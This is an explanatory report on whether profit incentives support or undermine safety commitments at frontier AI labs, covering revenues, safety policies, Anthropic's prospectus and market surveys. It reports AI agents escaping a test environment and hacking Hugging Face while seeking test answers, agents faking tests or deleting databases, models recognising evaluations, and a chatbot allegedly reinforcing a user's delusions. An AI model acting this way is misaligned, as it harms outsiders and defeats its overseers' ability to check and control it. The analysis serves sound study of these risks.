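# Profit incentives and safety commitments at frontier AI companies

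## What do frontier AI companies sell, and what have they promised about safety?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability and sell access to them. Most have also publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and misuse, and hold them back if the danger is too great. People disagree about whether the profit motive helps the labs keep these promises or gives them reasons not to. The answer depends partly on what the labs sell, whom they sell it to, and exactly what they promised.

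Five labs matter most here. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, the AI lab of Alphabet's subsidiary Google, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released what it calls its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in 2026. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and belongs to the rocket company SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

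### How the labs earn money

Most people encounter these models through a chatbot with free and paid versions. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI also began selling ads in ChatGPT. By early December, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

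Business customers bring in more revenue. An employer can buy access for its staff, and a software company can connect its own product to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and pay according to how much it uses the model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now supply more than half of its revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Anthropic charges mainly by usage and expects to continue. More than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September, and its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Both labs also sell through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft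 and Google.

Customers who pay by usage can cut their spending quickly, so a disappointing product can reduce a lab's revenue within weeks. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter put much of the blame on the lackluster debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2, Hindustan Times reported.

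OpenAI and Anthropic rely on revenue from customers and on loans and investment from investors. Alphabet and Meta pay for AI out of older, larger businesses. The table compares the four companies for July to September 2026. The figures differ in quality. OpenAI is private, and its results leaked from a presentation to investors, as Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's come from a regulatory filing, which Nolan summarised in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Alphabet and Meta published their own results. Xinhua reported Alphabet's in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Meta's are in a company release (Meta, 2026).

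| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | Dina |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | Nolan |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | +$40.6 billion | Xinhua |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | +$13.0 billion | Meta |

The figures in the first two rows are not calculated in quite the same way for both companies. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the figure Landymore gives in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Anthropic's loss already includes such pay, along with $2 billion of charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity. On its own adjusted measure, Anthropic made 15 cents on each dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost $1.09. The revenue gap is probably a little smaller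 than it looks, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

Anthropic's net loss for the same quarter was a far larger number, $23.3 billion, but most of it is an accounting entry. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are debts that the holders can exchange for shares. When the company's estimated value rose, the estimated value of those debts rose too, but no cash left the company as a result.

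Neither lab is short of money for now. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on the same date, and in November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares on the stock market, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But both have signed computing contracts worth many times their yearly revenue, and will need fast growth or patient investors to honor them.

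Alphabet, by contrast, earned $82.0 billion from advertising and $30.7 billion from its cloud business in the quarter, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Meta also relies on advertising, and its profit would have been $9.9 billion higher without a charge for settling claims about social media and teenagers' mental health. A failed AI model would embarrass either company without bankrupting it, so they can in principle be more patient about AI than OpenAI or Anthropic. They still face pressure from investors, though. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the quarter and Meta spent $34.9 billion, much of it for AI, and in both cases this was more than the rest of the business could cover from its cash flow. Alphabet's shares fell almost 9% in after-hours trading on the day of its results.

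### Two meanings of "safety"

*Product safety* means protecting paying customers and users from errors, leaks, deception and other failures that they would notice and object to. For example, if a bank uses a model to answer its clients' letters and the model reveals one client's balance to another, the bank will notice and complain, and it may take its business elsewhere.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large harm, mostly to people who are not customers, through misuse of a model or loss of human control over it. For example, somebody with a little training in biology could buy a subscription and get effective help with a weapon that could start an epidemic. The customer would have no complaint, since the model did what they paid for, but the victims would be strangers who never bought anything.

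Much of the disagreement about profit and safety comes from using the word "safety" for both cases. Someone who argues that safety is good for business often has the bank in mind, while someone who argues that profit undermines safety is thinking of the epidemic. Each can have good evidence that doesn't bear on the other's claim.

Commercial incentives and safety goals do overlap. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic has warned investors that its models could act against a user's intentions, for example by gaining access to somebody else's computer systems, and that the consequences could grow more severe as models gain autonomy. A coding assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product today, and the same flaw in a much more capable system could endanger everyone, so a company that fixes it for its customers may also be reducing the larger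 risk. How far this helps depends on whether the methods that satisfy customers also work on the dangerous cases, which is an empirical question.

Economists call the kind of harm the strangers suffer an externality. It is a cost that falls on people other than those who make or buy a product, so the product's price doesn't include it. A factory that pollutes a river without compensating the fishermen downstream can sell its goods for less than their full cost.

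### What the companies have promised

A safety commitment is a public promise by a company about testing, safeguards, pauses or disclosure. Most are voluntary, and the company can revise most of them. The several kinds of commitment differ more in who can change the promise and the consequences for a company that breaks it than in their wording.

The most detailed kind is the *frontier safety policy*, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025, including those of all five labs above. The usual policy works in steps:

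1. The company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model would need extra safeguards. One of Anthropic's was the ability to give significant help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical education.
2. The company tests its models, typically during training and before release, to see whether they are near the threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and adds barriers against misuse.
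4. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company stops.

The fourth step is the expensive one, and the policies cover it least thoroughly. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Among the five labs, only xAI had no condition for halting development. The wording also varies in strength. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model whose critical risks it cannot mitigate, whereas xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". All twelve companies allowed for changes to their policies, and several have made them. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering further changes to its own.

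A company can change its frontier safety policy when it likes. Until recently, the penalty for ignoring one was bad publicity. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes, and OpenAI about every thirteen. Developers still choose their own thresholds, and may rewrite them as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it much easier to penalize a company for breaking its current policy than for adopting a weaker one.

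Governments have collected safety promises from several companies at once. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed at the White House to test their models before release, let outsiders take part in the testing, protect model weights and share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. No single company can change these shared agreements, but any of them can ignore its part because neither agreement carries a penalty. By December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had published a policy, according to METR. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a flagrantly false safety claim might qualify.

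Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, shareholders can vote to give up the status. Only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue on that ground.

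Executives have also made promises about safety, which put little at stake beyond their own reputations. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the company would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

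### The prospectus as evidence

Anthropic's sale of shares produced a prospectus, a document that lawyers review more closely than most blog posts about safety. Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus on a form called the S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The company describes its business, its finances, its ownership and the risks it sees, and the commission reviews the draft. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought the shares can sue if the document contained a materially false statement or left out something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable.

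Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). It also conceded that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Companies have much more legal reason to list a danger than to omit it, because investors who were warned will find it hard to complain later. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. The warnings show that Anthropic considered these dangers real enough to disclose, but not how much it would give up to avoid them.

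The need to attract investors can also have the opposite effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzed the filing closely in the newsletter thezvi, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own and that most such measures would have to apply to the whole industry. That is much more cautious than what Amodei promised three and a half weeks later, on the first day of trading.

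OpenAI has no public prospectus yet. It plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Until it files one, outsiders will know more about Anthropic's risks and finances than about OpenAI's. It would be unfair to judge Anthropic more harshly for admitting to more dangers, because it was required to list them.

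Two claims about these companies need testing. The first is that the profit motive encourages safety, because customers prefer models they can trust and a lab that wants their money will spend on safety without being forced to. The second is that competition for profit erodes safety, because a lab that spends time and money protecting people other than its customers falls behind rivals that don't, so each lab does less than it says is needed.

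## When does a safer AI system earn more money?

A lab earns more from a safer model when a fault the lab has fixed would have cost the buyer money and the buyer can tell that the fault is gone. This is clearest for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can read the answer and ignore it, but a company that assigns an agent a day's work gives it access to files, accounts and other software, and may look only at the finished result.

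### How a fault costs the seller money

Suppose a software company asks an agent to repair its billing program. The agent might report that it fixed a bug when it didn't, or rewrite a failing test so that the broken program passes. It might copy customers' records to an outside service, or delete a database it wasn't asked to touch. The company then pays for both the agent's work and the cleanup. Afterward, it either uses the agent less or has its staff check everything the agent does, which uses up much of the saving that made the agent worth buying.

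Suppose each job an AI system does is worth $50 to the buyer, but one job in 100 contains a fault that costs the buyer $1,000. The expected loss is $10 a job, so the buyer will pay at most $40. If the seller cuts the faults to one job in 500, the expected loss falls to $2 and the buyer will pay up to $48. The seller can therefore spend almost $8 a job on the fix and still earn more. Competition may force the seller to pass part of that gain to the buyer, but a seller that skips the fix will lose business to one that makes it.

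The calculation assumes the buyer knows how often faults occur. It also leaves out losses to third parties, because those losses don't change what the buyer will pay.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

*Alignment* is the work of making a model do what its developers or users intend. An *alignment tax* is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a model safer. The tax is negative when the safer model is also the better product. Some people in the field call alignment work an *alignment windfall* if a company expects it to raise profits within a year and also to help align far more powerful systems later.

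The best-known historical example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 out of its earlier model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different skill from doing what a customer asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and retrained the model in three steps:

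1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The researchers trained GPT-3 further, so that it produced answers the reward model scored highly.

The researchers then tested the retrained models on requests from OpenAI customers whose data they had kept out of the training. The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred the retrained one 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the source, the rate of invented information fell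 from 41% to 21%.

The improvement took little computation. The final stage of training for the large model used 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. For the kinds of work its customers wanted, OpenAI could gain more by spending on alignment than by building a bigger model.

InstructGPT, a retrained version of GPT-3, at first did worse than the original on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in, though the model still lagged on a few tests. They warned that companies might not adopt a method with a high alignment tax, and saw the low tax here as good news. Overall, the retraining was a net gain, since people preferred the more obedient and truthful model by a wide margin.

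But InstructGPT's training reflected the preferences of customers and the contractors standing in for them. Ouyang and colleagues considered it perhaps the model's greatest limitation that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The training had made the model more useful to malicious customers as well as honest ones.

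### Three versions of the argument

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) that companies should pay for safety research out of self-interest, because they cannot charge for a model they have had to switch off. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and reported that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. By contrast, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which invented academic papers, after three days in 2022.

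Tay and Galactica failed in ways that the public could see almost immediately. Another of Belfield's examples, Meta's LLaMA model, fits the argument less well. Belfield criticized Meta for releasing the model's weights, which soon reached the message board 4chan. Belfield expected people there to use the model for disinformation and hate. Meta did not lose customers over the release. According to Aigazine, Llama was still the leading choice in 2025 among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

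In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, made an argument that relied less on buyers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He asked whether society would let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He expected the public, journalists, employees, boards and security agencies to react as abruptly as governments did to covid in March 2020. A lab without a convincing solution to alignment would then own a very valuable model that it couldn't release. Even if this happened in only half of possible futures, the solution would be worth a great deal.

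This prediction is as much about politics as markets, and events in 2026 tested an early version of it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other leading labs also disclosed incidents. Researchers and chief executives called for a slowdown, but the companies kept releasing models, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The public alarm came roughly as Aschenbrenner expected, but it did not keep unsafe systems off the market. Aschenbrenner was writing about much more powerful systems, so the prediction may still come true. But a lab that plans its spending around present conditions has less reason to act on it.

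Aschenbrenner also noted that if alignment methods became a major competitive advantage, labs might keep them as trade secrets. Rivals would then be unable to use those methods to make their own models safer.

A more recent version of the argument concerns companies that sell safety itself. *The case for AGI safety products* proposes businesses that sell tools for monitoring agents, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or examining how models work inside. It is a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for behavior such as scheming against their developers. The author estimates that companies spend 5% to 10% of their information technology budgets on computer security, and suggests they might come to spend similarly on controlling their AI systems. The post accompanied Apollo's change from a non-profit project into a public benefit corporation with products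 to sell, so the author had a stake in the conclusion.

The author acknowledges that the argument depends on *transfer*, meaning that whatever a company learns by protecting ordinary customers must also work on the dangerous systems of the future. Better control over who can open which files might transfer, since it restrains a dishonest employee and a disobedient AI in the same way. Theoretical research often has no customer, and the author would leave it to non-profits. The author also warns of "getting pulled sideways". A firm that sells safety tests to labs may find that the same labs pay more for tests of ability, or for training exercises that make models more capable. Its managers can justify the shift to themselves by reasoning that the extra income will fund safety work later.

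### Anthropic's claim that safety attracts businesses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the commercial case for safety for years. He told Fortune (2023) that many of the company's early customers were businesses that wanted a model that wouldn't behave unpredictably or make up facts. Two years later, Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025) reported that Amodei saw "synergies" between safety research and sales. He added that companies that depend on consumers' attention have a reason to make their products addictive, while business customers mostly want the work done. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) gives the broadest version of the claim, which is that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and the world needs the same models to avoid disaster.

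Some customers support the narrower claim about sales. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Companies in these industries handle other people's money and medical records under strict rules, so a leak would hurt them more than it would hurt most buyers. Kate Jensen, then head of Anthropic's business in the Americas, said more simply that customers care whether the model does what they asked.

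Kahn nevertheless concluded that Claude was winning business largely because it did the work better, especially in programming. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, adopted it for some office features because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. A lab would want to build a model that follows instructions accurately even if nobody there worried about catastrophe, although such a model can also be called "safe".

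In February 2026, however, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and made things "even harder" for itself "because we have all this safety stuff" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). The two statements are compatible if some safety work wins customers and some only costs money. Amodei did not say how much of the work was of each kind.

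Anthropic's prospectus also leaves open whether a safer AI system earns more money. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's unusual legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. In the risk section, Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive", warns that the returns are unclear, and says the work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, according to Hindustan Times. In a sample week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research. That figure is hard to interpret, since some safety research needs people more than chips, and work that also improves the product may be counted elsewhere. The warning about returns may be partly a legal precaution, but it is also some evidence that safety spending doesn't reliably pay for itself.

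Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as "prosaic", meaning as an ordinary engineering problem. This framing suits business buyers, who want to hear that their supplier has its faults under control, and it covers only the part of alignment that they pay for.

### What buyers pay for

In 2024, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked companies why they had changed models. The most common reason, by a small margin, was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). Respondents could give several reasons. The top answer also combined safety with security, and a company worried about security may only want to keep its own documents private. Menlo attributed part of Anthropic's growth that year to a new Claude model that had become the best available.

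Buyers' plans also differed from what they did. Business leaders told another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, that control drew them to open models more than low cost did. Control meant keeping their data secure and understanding why a model gave a particular answer. Some planned to split their usage equally between open and closed models in 2024 and after, up from 20% open in 2023, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*. But by mid-2025 closed models were doing 87% of the work, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Menlo Ventures, which had surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for that estimate, thought open models had failed to keep up and money was moving to a few high-performing closed ones. Buyers who had asked for control mostly chose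 performance, although closed models sold through a trusted cloud company may also have given some of them enough control.

Market share is a poor guide to the value of Anthropic's reputation for safety, partly because the available surveys disagree about Anthropic's share. One survey is by Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a poll of 100 large companies by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI. The Decoder reported the poll's main figures.

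| Survey | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, mid-2025 | Share of business usage | 25% | 32% | 20% | National Law Review |
| a16z, January 2026 | Share of spending that buyers expected for 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% | The Decoder |

Each investor's survey ranked the company it had invested in first. OpenAI disputed Menlo's numbers, but Kahn reported that figures the two labs gave investors in summer 2025 also put Anthropic slightly ahead in API sales, at $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion. The surveys also measured different things. In the a16z survey, 44% of companies were using Anthropic's models in their operations, far above Anthropic's expected 18% share of spending, because a company can use several suppliers and spend most of its money with one.

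This distinction matters even more for cheap open-weight models, many of them from China, which American startups and large companies began adopting in 2026. Suppose a business sends half its requests to a closed model and half to an open model that costs a tenth as much per request. Only about 9% of its spending then goes to the open model. The leading labs could therefore lose much of the usage while keeping most of the revenue. Aigazine reported Menlo's estimate that the open share had fallen from 19% to 11%, but the estimate dates from 2025 and so doesn't cover the newer shift.

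Usage is a better measure of exposure to harm than spending, because a model that costs almost nothing can do as much damage as an expensive one. Belfield recommended selling access through an API partly because the seller can then filter answers and watch for abuse. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control once customers run it on their own computers. Customers may prefer this because their data stays on those computers.

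Buyers will pay only so much for extra reliability. According to Kahn, most businesses at the end of 2025 were still willing to pay more for slightly better accuracy on important work, but that could change as the models become more alike. IBM was building a programming tool that combined Claude with other models. Rob Thomas, its chief commercial officer, thought the tool would have disappointed users without Claude and would probably have cost too much with Claude alone. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, a16z found that buyers were getting better at combining models to balance performance against cost.

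Anthropic's sales in 2026 fit this pattern. By September its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Growth then slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz blamed strong competition from OpenAI, several Claude models that users disliked, and problems with how long Anthropic kept Fable users' data. The complaint about data shows that buyers punish a supplier when they think their own information is at risk. The other causes were about quality, and Anthropic's reputation for caution did not protect it from them.

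### Good behavior and the appearance of it

Customers can reward only the behavior they notice. Critics soon replied to Belfield and Aschenbrenner that commercial pressure leads a lab to build a model that *appears* to do what users want. Such a model might behave differently when nobody is checking, or stop behaving well once it becomes much more capable.

InstructGPT showed a harmless form of the problem when it sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward modesty about what one knows. The model had learned to produce text that scored well, whether or not modesty was appropriate. Training on human approval can produce flattery in the same way.

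Suppose that the buyer in the earlier invented example notices only a quarter of the agent's faults, so the $10 loss on each job looks like $2.50. Cutting the faults by four-fifths reduces the apparent loss to 50 cents, so the fix that was worth $8 to the seller is now worth only $2. If the seller instead leaves every fault in place but makes them all impossible to notice, the apparent loss falls to zero and the buyer will pay $2.50 more, which makes concealment more profitable than repair. Developers can conceal faults without intending to. If they train a model until the complaints stop, it may have fewer faults, or its faults may be harder to find.

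Buyers are poorly placed to judge which AI system is safer. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), a third of business respondents said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. Buyers may also be slow to leave a supplier that disappoints them. Only 11% of the teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed model providers in the previous year, although customers that use several models can move work between them without closing an account.

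Some buyers have expert help in choosing a model. More than half of business spending on AI in 2025 went to applications, according to Menlo Ventures (2025), and the companies that make them often choose the underlying model for their customers. A company like Salesforce can test models more thoroughly than a small clinic can, and it hears complaints from thousands of clients.

Anthropic told investors that its models may recognize when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted by Hindustan Times. If the developer cannot be sure how a model behaves outside a test, an ordinary customer is unlikely to find out before signing a contract.

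Current methods may also stop working as models improve. Training on human judgments requires people who can judge the model's output, and Aschenbrenner pointed out that nobody can reliably check 100,000 lines of code that are too complicated to understand. A lab can satisfy today's customers without solving that problem, so if it follows sales, it directs its research toward faults that people already notice.

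The best reply to the critics is that faults are harder to hide when agents work on long tasks. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 actions, a chatbot that gives one answer per conversation will show the fault in 0.1% of conversations. An agent that takes 500 actions per job will misbehave at least once in about 39% of jobs. An agent's mistakes also have consequences outside the conversation, as when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database. *The case for AGI safety products* cites this incident as an early, small version of the failures safety researchers had predicted, now visible to ordinary customers.

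The Hugging Face attack had a similar origin. OpenAI's agents broke out while looking for the answers to a test. A business that uses agents to write software has good reason to object to cheating on tests, so OpenAI can expect to earn money by removing the habit of cheating that led to the attack. In this case, customers want much the same thing as people who worry about loss of control.

An agent that takes 500 actions gives its owner 500 things to check, and most owners bought the agent to avoid that work. The owner will probably discover a faked software test when the program fails. But if the agent invents one figure in a long market analysis, the company may make a bad decision and blame market conditions rather than the agent.

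The argument that safety sells holds for faults that hurt the buyer in ways the buyer can trace, such as made-up facts in an answer that somebody checks, ignored instructions, leaked records, deleted files, and faked tests on software that later breaks. Critics are right that it fails for a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test, and for weaknesses that will matter only in a more powerful successor. It also fails for flattery that customers enjoy and for help with harming someone else, because customers won't complain about either.

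It is harder to say whether reducing skilled deception during long tasks earns the seller more money, because that depends on how well buyers can check the work. If monitoring tools let the buyer in the example notice three-quarters of the faults instead of one quarter, the value of the repair to the seller rises from $2 a job to $6, and faults become much harder to conceal. *The case for AGI safety products* calls monitoring the most promising product of this kind and predicts broad demand for it, but concedes that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

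## Which risks does the market leave unaddressed?

When customers pay a lab for safety, they pay mainly to protect themselves. That leaves four gaps: harm to outsiders, safety that buyers can't observe, losses larger than the company can pay, and products that harm people who enjoy using them.

Even ordinary errors, the kind that hurt paying customers, can get less attention from a lab than its customers would like.

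### Why a lab may underspend on ordinary errors

Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, modeled this problem mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). In the model, one lab sells access to its AI system to several competing firms, which use it in their own products. The firms might be travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine, but the lab loses nothing directly.

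The lab and the agencies can both make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training. They act in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the lab over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Everyone wants the highest profit and anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy works backward from the last one.

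An agency's cost of producing one unit of its service is

c = a + b/n^β

Each unit costs a fixed amount, *a*, plus an extra accident cost that shrinks as *n* grows. Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data behind the agency's chatbot. The fixed amount covers ordinary production and any accidents that training can't remove, so it would remain even with unlimited data. The extra accident cost is *b* when *n* is 1, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it.

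Suppose *a* is $1.00, *b* is $0.40 and β is 0.5. The service costs $1.40 with one unit of data, $1.20 with four and $1.10 with sixteen. The second reduction takes four times as much new data as the first and saves half as much money.

The lab's data are less relevant to travel than an agency's own, so Tsoy gives them less weight. With one possible weighting, 10,000 of the lab's examples help an agency as much as 100 of its own, but the lab's examples help every agency at once.

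Each agency adds data until the next example would cost more than it saves. Each therefore has a target for the total amount of data and supplies whatever the lab has not. If the lab supplies more, the agencies supply less, but the total never falls.

Competition leads agencies to aim for more safety training than would maximize the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. With five agencies, fairly similar services and β at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 76% more safety training than would maximize the industry's profit.

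More competition can reduce the total amount of safety training. Extra competitors shrink each agency's business, and an agency with fewer sales saves less by reducing the cost of each sale.

The lab's safety training saves money for the agencies, and the lab can recover that money only through fees it negotiates after paying for the training. Suppose the training would cost $1.5 million and save five agencies $400,000 each, or $2 million in all. If the lab can get half of the savings through higher fees, it would collect only $1 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though the six companies together would have been $500,000 better off. The agencies would be willing to contribute, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

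Tsoy says the lab may underinvest in safety, but when the agencies compete fiercely, they can value safety so highly that the lab invests more in it than would be best for the industry.

A government can respond by setting a minimum safety standard, either for the lab's system or for the agencies' finished chatbots. A standard below what the companies already do changes nothing. A higher one increases the total amount of safety training, even after each side adjusts to the other. When the agencies are also doing some training, a moderate standard for the lab raises the industry's profit as well, because the lab then does training that all the companies wanted but none would pay for alone. A standard that is too strict can lead the agencies to stop using AI, or the lab to leave the market.

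These results assume perfect enforcement and depend on how Tsoy models the market. Tsoy notes that weak safety rules could backfire in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had a single buyer and a different cost formula.

Tsoy's analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risk. It models only one lab, so it also leaves out any race between labs. *b* includes only the reputational losses and penalties that fall on the agencies. If an accident badly hurts a stranger but the agency suffers no penalty or reputational loss, *b* stays the same and nobody in the model has a reason to prevent the accident.

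### Harm to outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's complaint, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarizes.

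Customers have reason to object to the cheating that led to the attack, but not to the poorly secured test environment that allowed it. They never use that environment, and few would pay more for a model because its developer had tested it in a more secure one.

A lab's product can also harm outsiders when the customer is content with it. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI that December in what Fortune (2025) called the first case to tie a chatbot to a homicide. A related suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). If so, he may have been satisfied with its answers even though his mother, who had no part in the conversation,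 was in danger.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The commercial incentive could even work against safety here, because a lab that reports customers to the police may protect strangers but lose other customers who want their conversations to stay private.

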